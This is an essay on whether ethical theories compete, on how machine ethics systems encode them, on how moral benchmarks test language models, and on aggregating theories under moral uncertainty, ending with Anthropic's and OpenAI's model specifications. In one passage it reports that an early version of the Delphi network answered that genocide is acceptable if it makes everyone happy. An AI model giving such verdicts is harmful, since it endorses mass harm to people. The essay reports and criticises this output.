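Crisp allows that the three theories could reach the same verdicts. A deontologist might require people to follow basic rules against lying and similar acts. A consequentialist might require the same because following the rules is the best way to maximise utility, and an egoist might do so because guilt and punishment make wrongdoing against a person's own interest. He thinks such complete agreement would be very rare.

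On his view, however, it is conceptually impossible for the theories to agree in their explanations. If a deontologist came to believe that promises matter only through their effect on overall good, she would have become a consequentialist. This is also why he thinks consequentializing fails. "Keep your promises, because keeping promises is right" has the same practical implications as a rule against producing any outcome that includes a promise you broke, but the two give different explanations, so replacing the first with the second preserves the deontologist's advice without preserving her theory.

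The argument is strong because it depends on what each theory excludes. Crisp says it is almost undeniable that people should maximise utility *other things equal*. A deontologist can add this to her list of principles, but she can't accept that utility is the only thing on the list.

Kagan could accept all of this. He already treats deontology and factoral consequentialism as rivals, and his claim concerns utilitarianism, contractarianism and virtue theory. Crisp's argument does not show that contractarianism competes with a claim about the factors, because contractarianism is not among his three main theories.

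He might try to extend the argument by saying that "ultimate" covers every level. If a contractarian explains the importance of promises by an agreement, then Maria's promise looks like a derivative reason, as friendship does for the utilitarian. But the two cases differ. If visiting the friend in hospital would produce slightly less good than staying at home, the friendship gives the utilitarian no reason to go. If breaking Maria's promise would do slightly more good than keeping it, the promise still counts in favour of helping her friend, provided the bargainers chose a rule that gives promises weight of their own.

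Crisp has a different complaint against explanations of this kind. Someone may believe that hanging an innocent man is wrong because it is unjust, and that this has nothing to do with whether the best rules forbid it. Rule consequentialists can agree with her that injustice counts against the hanging, but they disagree about whether anything further explains why it counts. This dispute is about foundations. Views can compete at each of Kagan's levels, but that does not make a claim about what counts a rival to a claim about why it counts.

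Crisp doesn't think rivalry requires philosophers to be combative. He thinks that if equally competent people disagree with someone, and she has no reason to think they are more likely to be mistaken than she is, she should suspend judgement and look for what is right in their views. He compares moral philosophers to cavers who are lost in the dark and all disagree about how to escape. At most one of them can be right, but they will do better if each looks for flaws in her own plan as well as in the others'.

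### Dewey and Rorty on doing without a winner

The American philosopher John Dewey doubted that there was one correct route for moral philosophers to find. In a 1930 Paris lecture, "Three Independent Factors in Morals", he argued that the good, duty and virtue have separate sources in human experience. Fesmire (2018) explains in *Beyond Moral Fundamentalism* that Dewey traced the good to people's aspirations, duty to the obligations that bind them, and virtue to what they approve of in one another. Dewey associated these with Aristotle, Kant and the British moralists respectively. He thought each tradition had taken one real part of moral life and tried to derive the others from it. Kantians, for example, call a trait a virtue because it fits what they have already determined to be a duty.

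Dewey thought these derivations failed because the three can conflict. Maria hopes to do some good at the food bank, her friend has a claim on her, and her neighbours might admire either her loyalty or her public spirit. She may be unsure what to do even if she hasn't miscalculated or overlooked a fact. Dewey thought that conscientious people often feel this uncertainty most strongly, because the conflict is part of the situation.

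Like Kagan, Dewey separates matters that others combine. But Dewey's three factors can conflict, because they all bear directly on what Maria should do, whereas Kagan's three theories can fit together because they do different jobs. In Kagan's terms, Dewey is a pluralist about the factors, and his view contradicts utilitarianism just as Ross's does. Dewey keeps the concern behind each tradition but denies that any of them is the whole of ethics.

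He therefore has to give up a supreme principle that would settle such conflicts. On Fesmire's account, a moral problem rarely has a single theoretically correct diagnosis and may have more than one acceptable solution. People have to try out their choices and learn from what happens. Some choices are still better than others, but Maria will have no formula for making hers on Friday evening.

A utilitarian can also question whether the conflict shows that morality has several independent sources, as Dewey thinks. Suppose people generally do more good when they have a strong habit of keeping promises. If Maria has this habit, she will feel torn whenever breaking a promise would do more good, even if only results count. The experience of conflict is some evidence for several independent sources, but it does not rule out a single one.

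Amélie Rorty (2010), in *Questioning Moral Theories*, rejects more than Dewey does. She denies that morality is a distinctive domain with its own overriding norms or privileged way of reasoning. She also rejects the idea that moral theories are "competing 'winner takes all'" accounts of what people should do and why. She sees them as heuristic aids that offer reminders, questions, warnings and ideals for deliberation. On her view, people try to organise this material into a system, but no single plan covers all of it.

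Theories used in this way do not contradict one another. Maria can sensibly tell herself both "consider everyone who will be affected" and "remember what you promised" without first deciding which theory of ethics is true. Suikkanen also recommends choosing theories for their usefulness, but he assumes for the sake of argument that there is a correct set of verdicts for them to match. Rorty's proposal depends less on this assumption, because a reminder can be useful without implying any particular verdict.

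But reminding someone of a consideration does not explain why it matters. After Maria has considered the food bank and her promise, her two friends can still disagree about whether the promise matters in its own right or only through its effects. Each could also use the other's theory as a heuristic without believing it. The utilitarian might go through Ross's list of duties before every important decision to notice harms he would otherwise miss, and still think Ross was wrong about why those harms matter.

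## Which part of an ethical theory a program needs

Maria can use moral theories as reminders, as Rorty suggests, without settling the dispute between them. Someone who builds moral standards into software has less freedom, because the program must either keep or break a promise when breaking it would lead to a slightly better result.

Machine ethics, the field that studies how to build such software, usually presents the designer with a choice between consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 49 papers describing 48 systems and sorted them by type of theory. They used the three usual types and added particularism, which denies that general principles fit every situation, and categories for hybrid, configurable and ambiguous systems. They did not give contractarianism its own category.

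Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a rule-utilitarian program could run much like a deontological one, perhaps with the same rules. The two would differ mainly in why the rules have authority and in how much the agent's mental states matter. In Kagan's terms, the programs could share their factors but differ in their foundations, and nobody could tell them apart from their behavior.

Bench-Capon's *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (2019) compares the three approaches using Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, each agent chooses to work or play. A worker stores enough food for winter and a surplus for feasting. A player has no food in winter and dies unless a worker gives up the feast to feed it.

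A deontological designer removes forbidden acts from the program's options. A consequentialist designer writes a program that searches ahead, as a chess program does, for the outcome with the highest score. A virtue-based program also predicts consequences, but it weighs the arguments for and against each act by an ordering of needs. A program that ranked its own feast above another agent's survival would be selfish.

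All three programs can end up working through the summer, but the consequentialist one needs to consider more than pleasure. If only pleasure counts, a short and merry life might be better than a long and dull one. Bench-Capon therefore adds the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which food comes before self-fulfilment, and later uses the same hierarchy to define selfishness and altruism. The consequentialist and virtue ethics programs both depend heavily on this ranking of needs, which neither theory itself supplies.

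Bench-Capon accepts that the designer has to provide the utility function, the rules or the priorities among virtues. He also treats the contracts of Rawls and Scanlon as ways of generating rules for a deontological program, much as Kagan would. His advice concerns decision procedures, not what makes acts right. He recommends rules for small, predictable systems, calculation for larger but well-defined ones, and virtues where the designer can't foresee the situations.

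### What a specification must contain

Kagan does not discuss software, so what follows is an application of his distinctions and not a claim of his own. Suppose Maria has an assistant program that answers requests for her time. On Friday evening it must accept or decline the food bank's request, knowing that she has promised to help her friend move. Its specification has to settle at least four things:

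- **Factors.** Does the program consider only results, or promises as well?
- **Their exact content.** Is "I'll try to come on Saturday" a promise?
- **Their weights.** How much extra good justifies breaking a promise, and does the answer depend on what else is true of the case?
- **A decision procedure.** How does the program estimate results, and when should it stop and ask Maria?

The names of the theories supply very different amounts of this.

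| Name in the specification | What it settles | What the programmer still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Only well-being has weight of its own | What well-being is, and how to estimate it |
| Deontology | Something besides results has weight | What that is, and how much weight it has |
| Contractarianism | The right principles are those the bargainers would agree to | Who the bargainers are, what they judge, and what they would choose |
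| Virtue theory | Character comes first | Which traits are good, and what someone with them would do |

Utilitarianism supplies the most of what a program needs, because it gives every factor except well-being a weight of zero, but Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that different measures of utility can give different answers. The labels "contractarianism" and "virtue theory" supply none of the four items. Rawls's and Harsanyi's choosers picked opposite policies for the same three people, so a programmer told only to implement contractarianism could defend either policy.

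She could reply that the program might itself work out what the bargainers would choose whenever it needed a rule. That is possible in principle, but she would first have to describe the bargainers in full, and the program would still need a way to apply their rules to Maria's Saturday.

A program can also learn to make choices from people's judgements about many cases, without anyone listing the factors it uses. The people who judge the cases then supply the moral content, though perhaps nobody can say what it is. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, gives the example of Delphi, a neural network trained on human moral judgements. An early version's output was that users should commit genocide if it would make everyone happy. Singh argues that nobody can determine why, because the answer isn't based on an explicit theory.

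### A program that tests maxims

Singh wrote a program that applies a foundational device, Kant's test of universal law. The user enters a maxim with three parts: the circumstances, the act and the goal. For example, someone who is short of money might falsely promise to repay a loan in order to get cash easily. The program works out whether the act would still achieve its goal if everyone in those circumstances did the same. The false promise would not, so the program classifies it as prohibited. It classifies other maxims as permissible or obligatory.

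The program is a set of axioms and definitions in a theorem prover, software that searches for formal proofs. Singh takes this version of Kant's test from Korsgaard. In an older interpretation, the test is whether an act would become impossible if everyone adopted it. It is hard to use that version to condemn murder, because murder stays possible however many people commit it.

The program can't prove that lying is prohibited until someone defines lying for it. Singh defines it as knowingly saying something false with a goal that requires somebody to believe it, and assumes that if everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody will believe it. The program can then prove the prohibition. It permits joking, because a joke can amuse people who don't believe it. Singh also had to exclude maxims whose circumstances already include the act or the goal, such as eating breakfast when one is eating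 breakfast, because they made the system inconsistent.

A harder case is the murderer who comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is. Korsgaard argues that he must be concealing his purpose, so a person who misleads him is lying to a liar, which is permissible. Singh encodes three assumptions from her argument, and the program classifies the lie as permissible. But according to a comment beside the proof, those assumptions are not used, because they are too weak to produce a prohibition. The program therefore reaches the same verdict as Korsgaard without reproducing her explanation.

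Singh also checked the program against eight properties that a faithful version of Kant's test should have. It has all eight, while an earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy has two. Singh used the same checks while building the program, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks. The checks also measure how well the program fits Kantian ethics, not whether its verdicts are correct.

Maria's assistant would need more than this. Someone would have to decide whether her maxim is to break promises whenever she can do slightly more good, or to help food banks that are short of volunteers. Singh accepts that adding an irrelevant detail, such as "when my name is John Doe", can let a maxim pass the test, and that the program has no component for turning real situations into maxims. The test also sorts acts into categories, so if it classes both going to the food bank and helping the friend as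 permissible, the assistant still has to choose between them.

### A program that compares duties

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, started from the factors. Their 2006 program, MedEthEx, advises health workers whose patients have refused a recommended treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties are relevant to the choice: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. They belong to a standard list in medical ethics that draws heavily on Ross.

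The user answers questions about the case, and the program uses the answers to score each act on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. It then subtracts one act's scores from the other's. If trying again scores −1 on autonomy and accepting the refusal scores +1, the difference is −2. The program checks whether the three differences satisfy a rule and reports which act is preferable.

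The program had learned this rule from examples. The scheme allowed 18 cases, and the designers gave the program four of them, with the answers they believed ethicists agreed on. The rule it learned also gave the accepted answers in the other 14. Under the rule, one should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and there is either any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good.

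The rule never requires the worker to challenge a fully autonomous refusal, however much the patient stands to lose. It is therefore not a weighted sum, in which a large enough loss would outweigh the refusal. The rule is a small working example of Kagan's point that factors need not combine by addition.

The designers supplied the duties, the scale, the scoring method and the answers to the training cases, so the program learned only how the duties combine. It contains no account of why those duties matter, and doesn't need one to advise on these 18 cases. Such a foundation would become useful if ethicists disagreed about a case or a fourth duty were relevant, because the program could not learn the answer from an existing consensus.

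The Andersons reused the rule in EthEl, a system that reminds patients to take their medication. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do, how quickly, and how much benefit the patient could lose. As time passes, the scores change until the rule favours a reminder, and later a message to the doctor. Using the rule this way treats reporting the patient as equivalent to trying again to persuade him. Telling a third party arguably intrudes on him in a way that a second conversation does not, so the designers made a moral judgement even in reusing the rule.

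### A program that copies admirable people

In *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018) tried to formalize Linda Zagzebski's virtue theory. In her theory, people learn what honesty or courage is by finding someone they admire and studying that person's habits.

Their learning program observes what other agents do. It counts as admiring another agent's act if it is in a state that represents being pleased and believes that the act had positive utility. Once it has admired an agent often enough, it treats that agent as an exemplar. It then looks for acts that the exemplar repeats in different situations and generalizes from them. If the exemplar is truthful with Alice, Bob and Charlie, the program infers a habit of being truthful with anyone and adopts it.

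In a simulated market, a seller with one new item and one old item described both accurately. The learner observed this, acquired the habit, and described another item accurately when asked. The researchers had labeled the seller an exemplar in advance, so the simulation tested how the learner copied a habit without testing how it would choose whom to copy.

Kagan's virtue theorists judge character first, but Govindarajulu and colleagues' program starts by judging acts by their utility. It uses those judgements to identify admirable agents, and only then learns their traits. Its designers had to add the goodness of results as a factor before the program could learn anything about character. They leave the source of the utility function to future research.

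The imported factor is also part of the habit the program learned. The full habit is to say something when one believes that it is true and that saying it would have positive utility. It includes no instruction about unwelcome truths, whereas Hursthouse and Pettigrove's honest person has a reason not to lie about them.

Another problem is that the formalization counts any trait shared by enough virtuous agents as a virtue. If they all happened to take sugar in their coffee, that would count as a virtue too. A programmer who wants to exclude such habits needs a way to tell which traits matter morally, and watching good people does not provide one.

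### What tests of ethical theories measure

These three were research prototypes, and Singh describes the most recent as not ready for deployment. Much of the later work tests language models, which accept a dilemma in ordinary English and so avoid some of the translation that Singh left to the user. Researchers still have to decide what counts as following a theory.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues built the ETHICS benchmark (2021), a large set of moral questions for language models, with separate categories for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin argue in *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024) that these categories do not test the theories they are named after. The deontology questions are about moral rules, the utilitarianism questions are about which of two situations is more pleasant, and the virtue questions are about which character trait someone displays.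 Every major theory has room for rules, pleasure and traits. A rule utilitarian, for example, also follows rules but disagrees with a deontologist about how to select them, and none of the questions test that disagreement.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who both trained as philosophers, also relabelled 100 random items from each category. They disagreed with the original labels on 19% of the utilitarian pairs. They judged that 17% of the utilitarian items and 8% of the deontology items lacked the context needed to answer them. A model could answer 18% of the deontology items just by knowing what is physically impossible.

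With a sample of 100, the 19% figure has a margin of error of about eight points. Philosophical training also may not make someone a better judge of which situation is more pleasant. The argument about what the categories measure is more serious, because better labels would not resolve it. Maria's utilitarian friend and her deontologist friend could agree on every question about pleasantness and still disagree about her promise.

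Researchers still use these items. *Where Paths Split* (2026), a study of how to control moral reasoning inside language models, takes 13,700 of them and asks which situation is more pleasant "from a utilitarian perspective". Even with the added phrase, the question is about pleasure, not about what makes acts right.

*MoReBench* (2025) is a more careful attempt. Its main part contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, with criteria for good reasoning written by experts in moral philosophy. A smaller part contains 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five theories, and for these the experts wrote criteria for reasoning strictly within the given theory. Another language model then checked which criteria each answer met. The scores below, out of 100, are averages over the 2025 models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer ones have since replaced.

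| Theory | Average score | What the name specifies, in Kagan's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | 65.9 | A device and, on most readings, constraints |
| Benthamite act utilitarianism | 64.8 | A factor, with acts judged first |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | 58.0 | Character judged first, with flourishing as the device |
| Gauthierian contractarianism | 56.7 | A device: bargaining for mutual advantage |

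Individual models scored between 41.3 and 72 on the fifth theory, Scanlon's contractualism. All five are full theories by particular philosophers, so they settle much more than the labels in ETHICS do. *MoReBench* tests explanation as well as verdicts. Its criteria concern reasoning, so two answers can reach the same verdict and get different scores.

It does not separate the levels, however. To write criteria for a contractarian answer, an expert must first work out what the bargainers would agree to, and two experts could do this differently. A model might lose marks for misunderstanding the bargaining device or for deriving different factors from it than the expert did. The dilemmas may also partly explain the lower contractarian average, since each theory had its own set. The statistical analysis accounted for some models being better overall, but not for some sets being harder.

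A good score also does not show that a model would act on the theory. The main results are scores for the reasoning a model produces before its final answer, and for some commercial models only a summary of that reasoning is available. Across the main dilemmas, models whose reasoning scored higher did not reliably give higher-scoring final answers.

Newer tests also mix the levels. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) scores deontology by averaging universalizability, duty, honesty, respect for persons and human rights. Universalizability is a test for selecting principles, and such a test might select honesty and human rights. GPT-5 averaged 92.56 and people averaged 76.88, but a rule consequentialist who valued honesty and rights could also do well on much of this scale.

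*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts reasoning into kinds based on rules, outcomes, character and justifiability to others. But a contractualist who says that Maria should follow a rule nobody could reasonably reject is appealing to both a rule and justifiability. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) examines whether a model applies a named theory coherently when the wording changes but the moral conflict stays the same. Maria's assistant needs that consistency, but it could also apply the wrong factors consistently.

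A test could separate the levels by varying one thing at a time. A researcher could test whether a model gives promises weight of their own by describing Maria's original choice and then raising the amount of good at stake until the answer changed. A model that applied utilitarianism to each act would choose the food bank for a single extra unit of good. The researcher could test the foundation by asking whether her promise would still count if a general practice of keeping promises no longer did any good. A rule consequentialist would say no, and a follower of Ross would say yes.

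For ordinary Saturdays, Maria might need only the first test, since it bears directly on what her assistant will do. The second test matters if circumstances change. Suppose everyone gets an assistant like hers, and the assistants can find a replacement helper within minutes, so broken promises cause much less trouble. A program built on Ross's list would keep giving promises the same weight, but one built on rule consequentialism should check whether a more flexible rule would now be better.

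## Putting several ethical theories into one system

The designer of Maria's assistant may not know whether promises matter in themselves. She could build in the view she thinks most likely and ignore the others. A common alternative is to have the assistant weight several theories in each decision by how likely she thinks each one is.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend the standard version of this idea. They call a person's degree of belief in a theory her credence in it, and represent it with a number between zero and one. The strength of the reasons for choosing an act, according to a theory, is the act's choiceworthiness. If she has credence *C*₁ in a theory on which the act has choiceworthiness *W*₁, and so on for the other theories, the act's expected choiceworthiness is

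*C*₁*W*₁ + *C*₂*W*₂ + *C*₃*W*₃ + …

MacAskill and colleagues argue that she should choose the act with the highest total, provided that the figures are in comparable units.

MacAskill and colleagues reject the simpler policy of following the likeliest theory because it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose someone is 51% confident that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and 49% confident that it is much worse. She could seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to others. Refusing would be slightly wrong on the first view, but going ahead would be gravely wrong on the second. They think it would be reckless to go ahead just because the first view is slightly more likely.

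Even if moral truths are necessary, it makes sense to talk about the chances that a moral claim is true. The thousandth digit of pi is also necessarily what it is, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should be willing to pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7.

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, raised the different worry that a method that combines theories by maximising an expected value is not neutral between them. On many moral theories, people should not always maximise expected utility. MacAskill and colleagues can reply that their method determines which act is "appropriate" for a conscientious person who doesn't know which theory is true, not which act is right. They accept that an appropriate act can be wrong. In one of their examples, Susan thinks it equally likely that the welfare of chimpanzees matters and that it doesn't. Two of her options are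 each permissible on one view but extremely wrong on the other, and a third is slightly wrong on both. They think she should take the third, although she is certain that it is wrong.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) shows how to build the formula into a machine. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, and a designer can use the weighted sum as that reward. Ecoffet and Lehman credit Bogosian (2017) with the first discussion of moral uncertainty in AI, but say that he gave no concrete algorithms or experiments.

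### Counting the same factors twice

A person's credences in a set of theories have to add up to one, which makes sense only if no two of the theories can both be true. A weather forecaster can't divide her confidence between rain, dry weather and wind, because it may be both rainy and windy. On Kagan's account, utilitarianism and contractarianism can also both be true.

Suppose that breaking Maria's promise scores +10 on a consequentialist list of factors and −15 on a deontological one, and that keeping it scores 0 on both. If the designer finds the two lists equally likely, the expected choiceworthiness of breaking the promise is

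½ × 10 + ½ × (−15) = −2.5,

so the assistant keeps the promise. She then notices that her textbook also has a chapter on contractarianism, and adds it as a third equal entry. She has in mind a contract like Harsanyi's, with bargainers who judge acts one at a time, so it yields the same consequentialist factors and the same score of +10. The sum becomes

⅓ × 10 + ⅓ × (−15) + ⅓ × 10 ≈ +1.67,

and the assistant breaks the promise.

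The designer has added an explanation of why only results count, and the program has treated it as another theory in favour of breaking the promise, even though she has learned nothing new about promises or the food bank. If she then adds virtue theory, and she thinks a virtuous person keeps promises, the verdict changes back to keeping the promise.

| Entries, all with equal credence | Expected score for breaking the promise | What the assistant does |
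|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism and deontology | −2.5 | Keeps it |
| The same, plus contractarianism | +1.67 | Breaks it |
| The same three, plus virtue theory | −2.5 | Keeps it |

MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar problem when they criticise the policy of following the most likely theory. Suppose Sophie has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival, then realises that "utilitarianism" covers two slightly different theories and gives each 30%. The rival is now the theory she considers most likely, though her view of the case in front of her has not changed. Expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem, because two shares of 30% have the same effect as one of 60%. But Sophie only divided a credence she already had, whereas the designer took some of contractarianism's share from deontology, which fell from a half to a third. If the designer had instead divided the consequentialist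 half between a version with a contract and a version without one, the total would have stayed at −2.5.

If a contract has some appeal of its own, discovering that it supports the consequentialist factors might still be a good reason to think those factors are more likely to be correct. In this example, the assistant would break the promise only if the designer's credence in the consequentialist list rose above 60%. She would need an argument for a rise that large, and putting the list under a new chapter heading does not give her one.

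### Credences in rival lists

The formula does not need to change. MacAskill and colleagues usually assume that it covers "complete stand-alone moral theories", such as a particular form of utilitarianism, but they also allow it to cover partly specified theories or positions on single questions, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. It works in either case if the alternatives exclude one another. The designer can therefore assign credences to complete theories, each with its own device, focal point and weighted factors, or only to rival lists of factors.

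The two approaches are connected. Suppose that the designer is 40% confident that a contract explains the factors, but unsure which factors the bargainers would choose. She might divide her credence like this:

| | Only results count | Promises count too | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contract explains the factors | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Something else explains them | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

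The four inner cells are mutually exclusive, so they can go into the formula. The assistant needs only the totals in the bottom row to decide about Saturday, and these again give −2.5.

Contractarianism is no longer counted separately, but it can still affect the decision through what the designer thinks it implies. Suppose she becomes 70% confident in it, without changing her mind about which factors would follow if it were true or false. Her credence in the consequentialist list then falls to 37.5%, because she thinks bargainers would probably give promises weight of their own. The expected score for breaking the promise drops to about −5.6.

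### Putting the theories on one scale

The scores of +10 and −15 are comparable only by assumption. Halving the deontological score to −7.5 would bring the original two-theory calculation to +1.25, and the assistant would break the promise. A theory may imply that one wrong is twice as bad as another without specifying a unit, just as a temperature difference can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a designer who measured one theory in "utils" and another in "micro-utils" would give the second far too much influence.

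The designer might find a common unit if the deontologist also cares about results. Breaking the promise might score −15 on the deontologist's list because it gains 10 units of good but the promise weighs as much as 25. The designer could then measure both theories in units of good, but she would be assuming that results matter as much to the deontologist as to the consequentialist, which neither theory establishes. The method also fails if one theory is absolutist, because a score of minus infinity for breaking a promise would rule it out even if the designer had only a tiny credence in that theory.

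MacAskill and colleagues think that comparisons between theories are often possible, and they sometimes estimate them from judgements about cases. For example, they consider the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. They put the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,200, and it seems wrong to them to refuse to pay that much even for a one-in-ten chance of saving a drowning child. They infer that failing to give, if Singer is right, is at least ten times as serious as giving, if he is wrong, and that anyone with a credence of at least 0.1 in his conclusion should therefore give. They call this argument "very rough", and they are much less sure of their intuition when the chance of saving the child is one in a hundred.

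### Voting instead of adding

Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that utilitarianism and deontology may have no common scale. They therefore propose that a theory's influence should depend only on the designer's credence in it, not on the size of its scores. They tested two voting systems that follow this principle, using small simulated worlds based on the trolley problem.

In the first, called Nash voting, a separate subagent represents each theory and has a fixed budget of votes. The program multiplies each subagent's votes by the designer's credence in its theory. If there is only one decision, each subagent casts all its votes for its favourite act, so the theory with the higher credence wins however many people are on the track. With two decisions in a row, the subagents sometimes saved votes for the second, and the number of people began to affect the outcome.

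Nash voting also tended to miss compromises. In one test, the program could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. Pushing the man scored −1 under utilitarianism and −4 under deontology, while diverting the trolley scored −2 and −1. Doing nothing scored 0 under deontology, but its utilitarian score fell as the number of people on the main track grew. Diverting the trolley was a reasonable compromise, but apart from minor artifacts, Nash voting never selected it.

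The second system, variance voting, did choose the compromise when the credences were close. It divides each theory's scores by how widely they typically vary across the options and situations the program meets. But an option that no theory favours can then change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman showed this by adding a "doomsday" button to the standard trolley case. With ten people on the main track, the scores are:

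| | Divert the trolley | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −10 | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Suppose for simplicity that the program handles only this one case. Without the button, the gap between diverting the trolley and doing nothing is the same for both theories after the division, so the program diverts the trolley if utilitarianism has more than half the credence. Adding the button makes the utilitarian scores vary much more widely, so the utilitarian gap shrinks to about 0.06, while the deontological gap shrinks only to about 0.22. The program now diverts the trolley only if utilitarianism has more than 77% of the credence, even though neither theory would recommend pressing the button.

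The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that some defect of this kind is unavoidable. A voting system without randomness must let a single voter dictate the result if it ignores irrelevant options and never chooses an act that every voter ranks below another. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore expect designers to choose between imperfect systems.

Voting does not prevent double counting either. If utilitarianism, a contract theory with utilitarian factors, and deontology each receive a third of the votes, the first two outvote deontology two to one. The same could happen in a "moral parliament", in which delegates represent different moral views. AI Safety Book's *Moral Uncertainty* suggests that AI systems could simulate such a parliament, with delegates for important moral views or for stakeholders.

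### Systems that keep the theories apart

A program can also store several theories without combining them. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) describes a common format for Kantianism, divine command theory, utilitarianism and egoism, so that a program can switch between them. In one example, the program acts for a railway company in a trolley case. Utilitarianism and egoism favour diverting the train towards one worker to save five people, in egoism's case because five deaths would bring the company worse publicity than one. Kantianism and divine command theory forbid diverting it.

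Switching avoids double counting because only one theory operates at a time. But somebody has to choose the theory, and a menu of names can be misleading because one name can cover different views. Divine command theory, for example, is a foundation in Kagan's sense. Rautenbach and Keet take God's commands to be the Ten Commandments, but William Paley thought that God wills people to maximise utility. If Maria selected "divine command theory", her assistant would need to know which of these she meant.

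*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes HERA, a project that expresses several ethical principles as logical formulas and uses them to work out which acts are permissible. A person has to supply the program's causal model, which the program cannot revise when circumstances change. Comparing principles could show Maria that they conflict about Saturday, but the assistant would still have to answer the food bank.

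### Letting people settle the weights

A designer who distrusts her own credences could base the weights on other people's views. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) proposes representing moral disagreement in society with a few classes of people, each with distinct moral preferences. If a utilitarian and a contractarian both want promises broken for a small gain, counting both is not a mistake, because they are two people. Sorting people by their preferences also works better than sorting them by theory, since two contractarians may want opposite things.

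The share of people who hold a view is not the probability that it is true. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that collecting people's opinions only moves the moral problem, because a designer still has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They make the same criticism of systems that learn from human feedback, where these decisions may be hidden inside a trained model.

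Baum and Slavkovik also separate scoring the options from deciding which are permissible. In their example, a program must decide whether to censor the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Suppose censoring it scores 3 and leaving it up scores 4. If every option with a positive score is permissible, the program may do either, though leaving the photograph up is better. If only the best option is permissible, the program must leave the photograph up, even though the scores are the same.

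### Giving each theory a different job

Kagan's account suggests that the designer could use each theory for a different purpose instead of giving each a share of the vote. A contract might justify the assistant's list of factors, which might include both results and promises, and training might give the assistant a habit of keeping promises without calculating. Contractarianism, deontology and virtue theory would then all contribute to the design, and nobody would have to compare their scores.

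But layering cannot settle a dispute within a single layer. If the designer is unsure whether promises belong on the list of factors, a contract helps only if she can work out what the bargainers would choose. Otherwise she still has two rival lists and needs credences or some other way to choose between them.

The layers can also recommend different acts. Suppose the designer combines a consequentialist list of factors with a habit of keeping promises. On Saturday the factors favour the food bank and the habit favours Maria's friend. If the factors always override the habit, the assistant gains nothing from having it. If the habit always overrides the factors, the assistant will keep a trivial promise even when someone's life is at stake. Pettit's "red flag" is a compromise in which the assistant follows the habit until the stakes look unusually high. The designer still has to decide how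 high, which is again a question about weights.

A change in one layer may not reach the others. If the contract came to support a more flexible rule about promises, somebody would have to notice the change and retrain the assistant's habit.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI specify

Two leading developers have published documents on how their language models should behave, and neither bases its guidance on a single ethical theory. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is Anthropic's "final authority" on its vision for its model Claude. According to Anthropic, Amanda Askell wrote most of it. She also supplied one of the examples in *Moral Uncertainty*.

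Anthropic's summary, *Claude's new constitution*, describes the central ethical aim as making Claude "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", including when people are uncertain or disagree about morality. The company can want a model with good character without believing that character should be judged before acts or rules, even though the aim sounds like virtue theory. Anthropic says it uses words such as "virtue" because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts.

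The constitution also declines to adopt "a fixed ethical framework" and refers instead to "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". The blogger rickmossart quotes this passage in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’* and finds it too weak as guidance. "Calibrated uncertainty" resembles the idea of credences, but the phrase does not specify which positions are rivals or how to combine them. A model that divided its confidence equally among the theories in an ethics textbook would repeat the designer's mistake about Maria's promise.

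Ethical judgement is only part of Claude's constitution. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* that the constitution also ranks the parties Claude answers to, with Anthropic first, then businesses that build on Claude, then users. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution and that training may not always produce the behaviour it describes.

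OpenAI relies more openly on a ranking of instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. The models should follow a "chain of command" made up of the Model Spec, which is OpenAI's published guidance, and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI takes this approach because it values people's autonomy and intellectual freedom. If its models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

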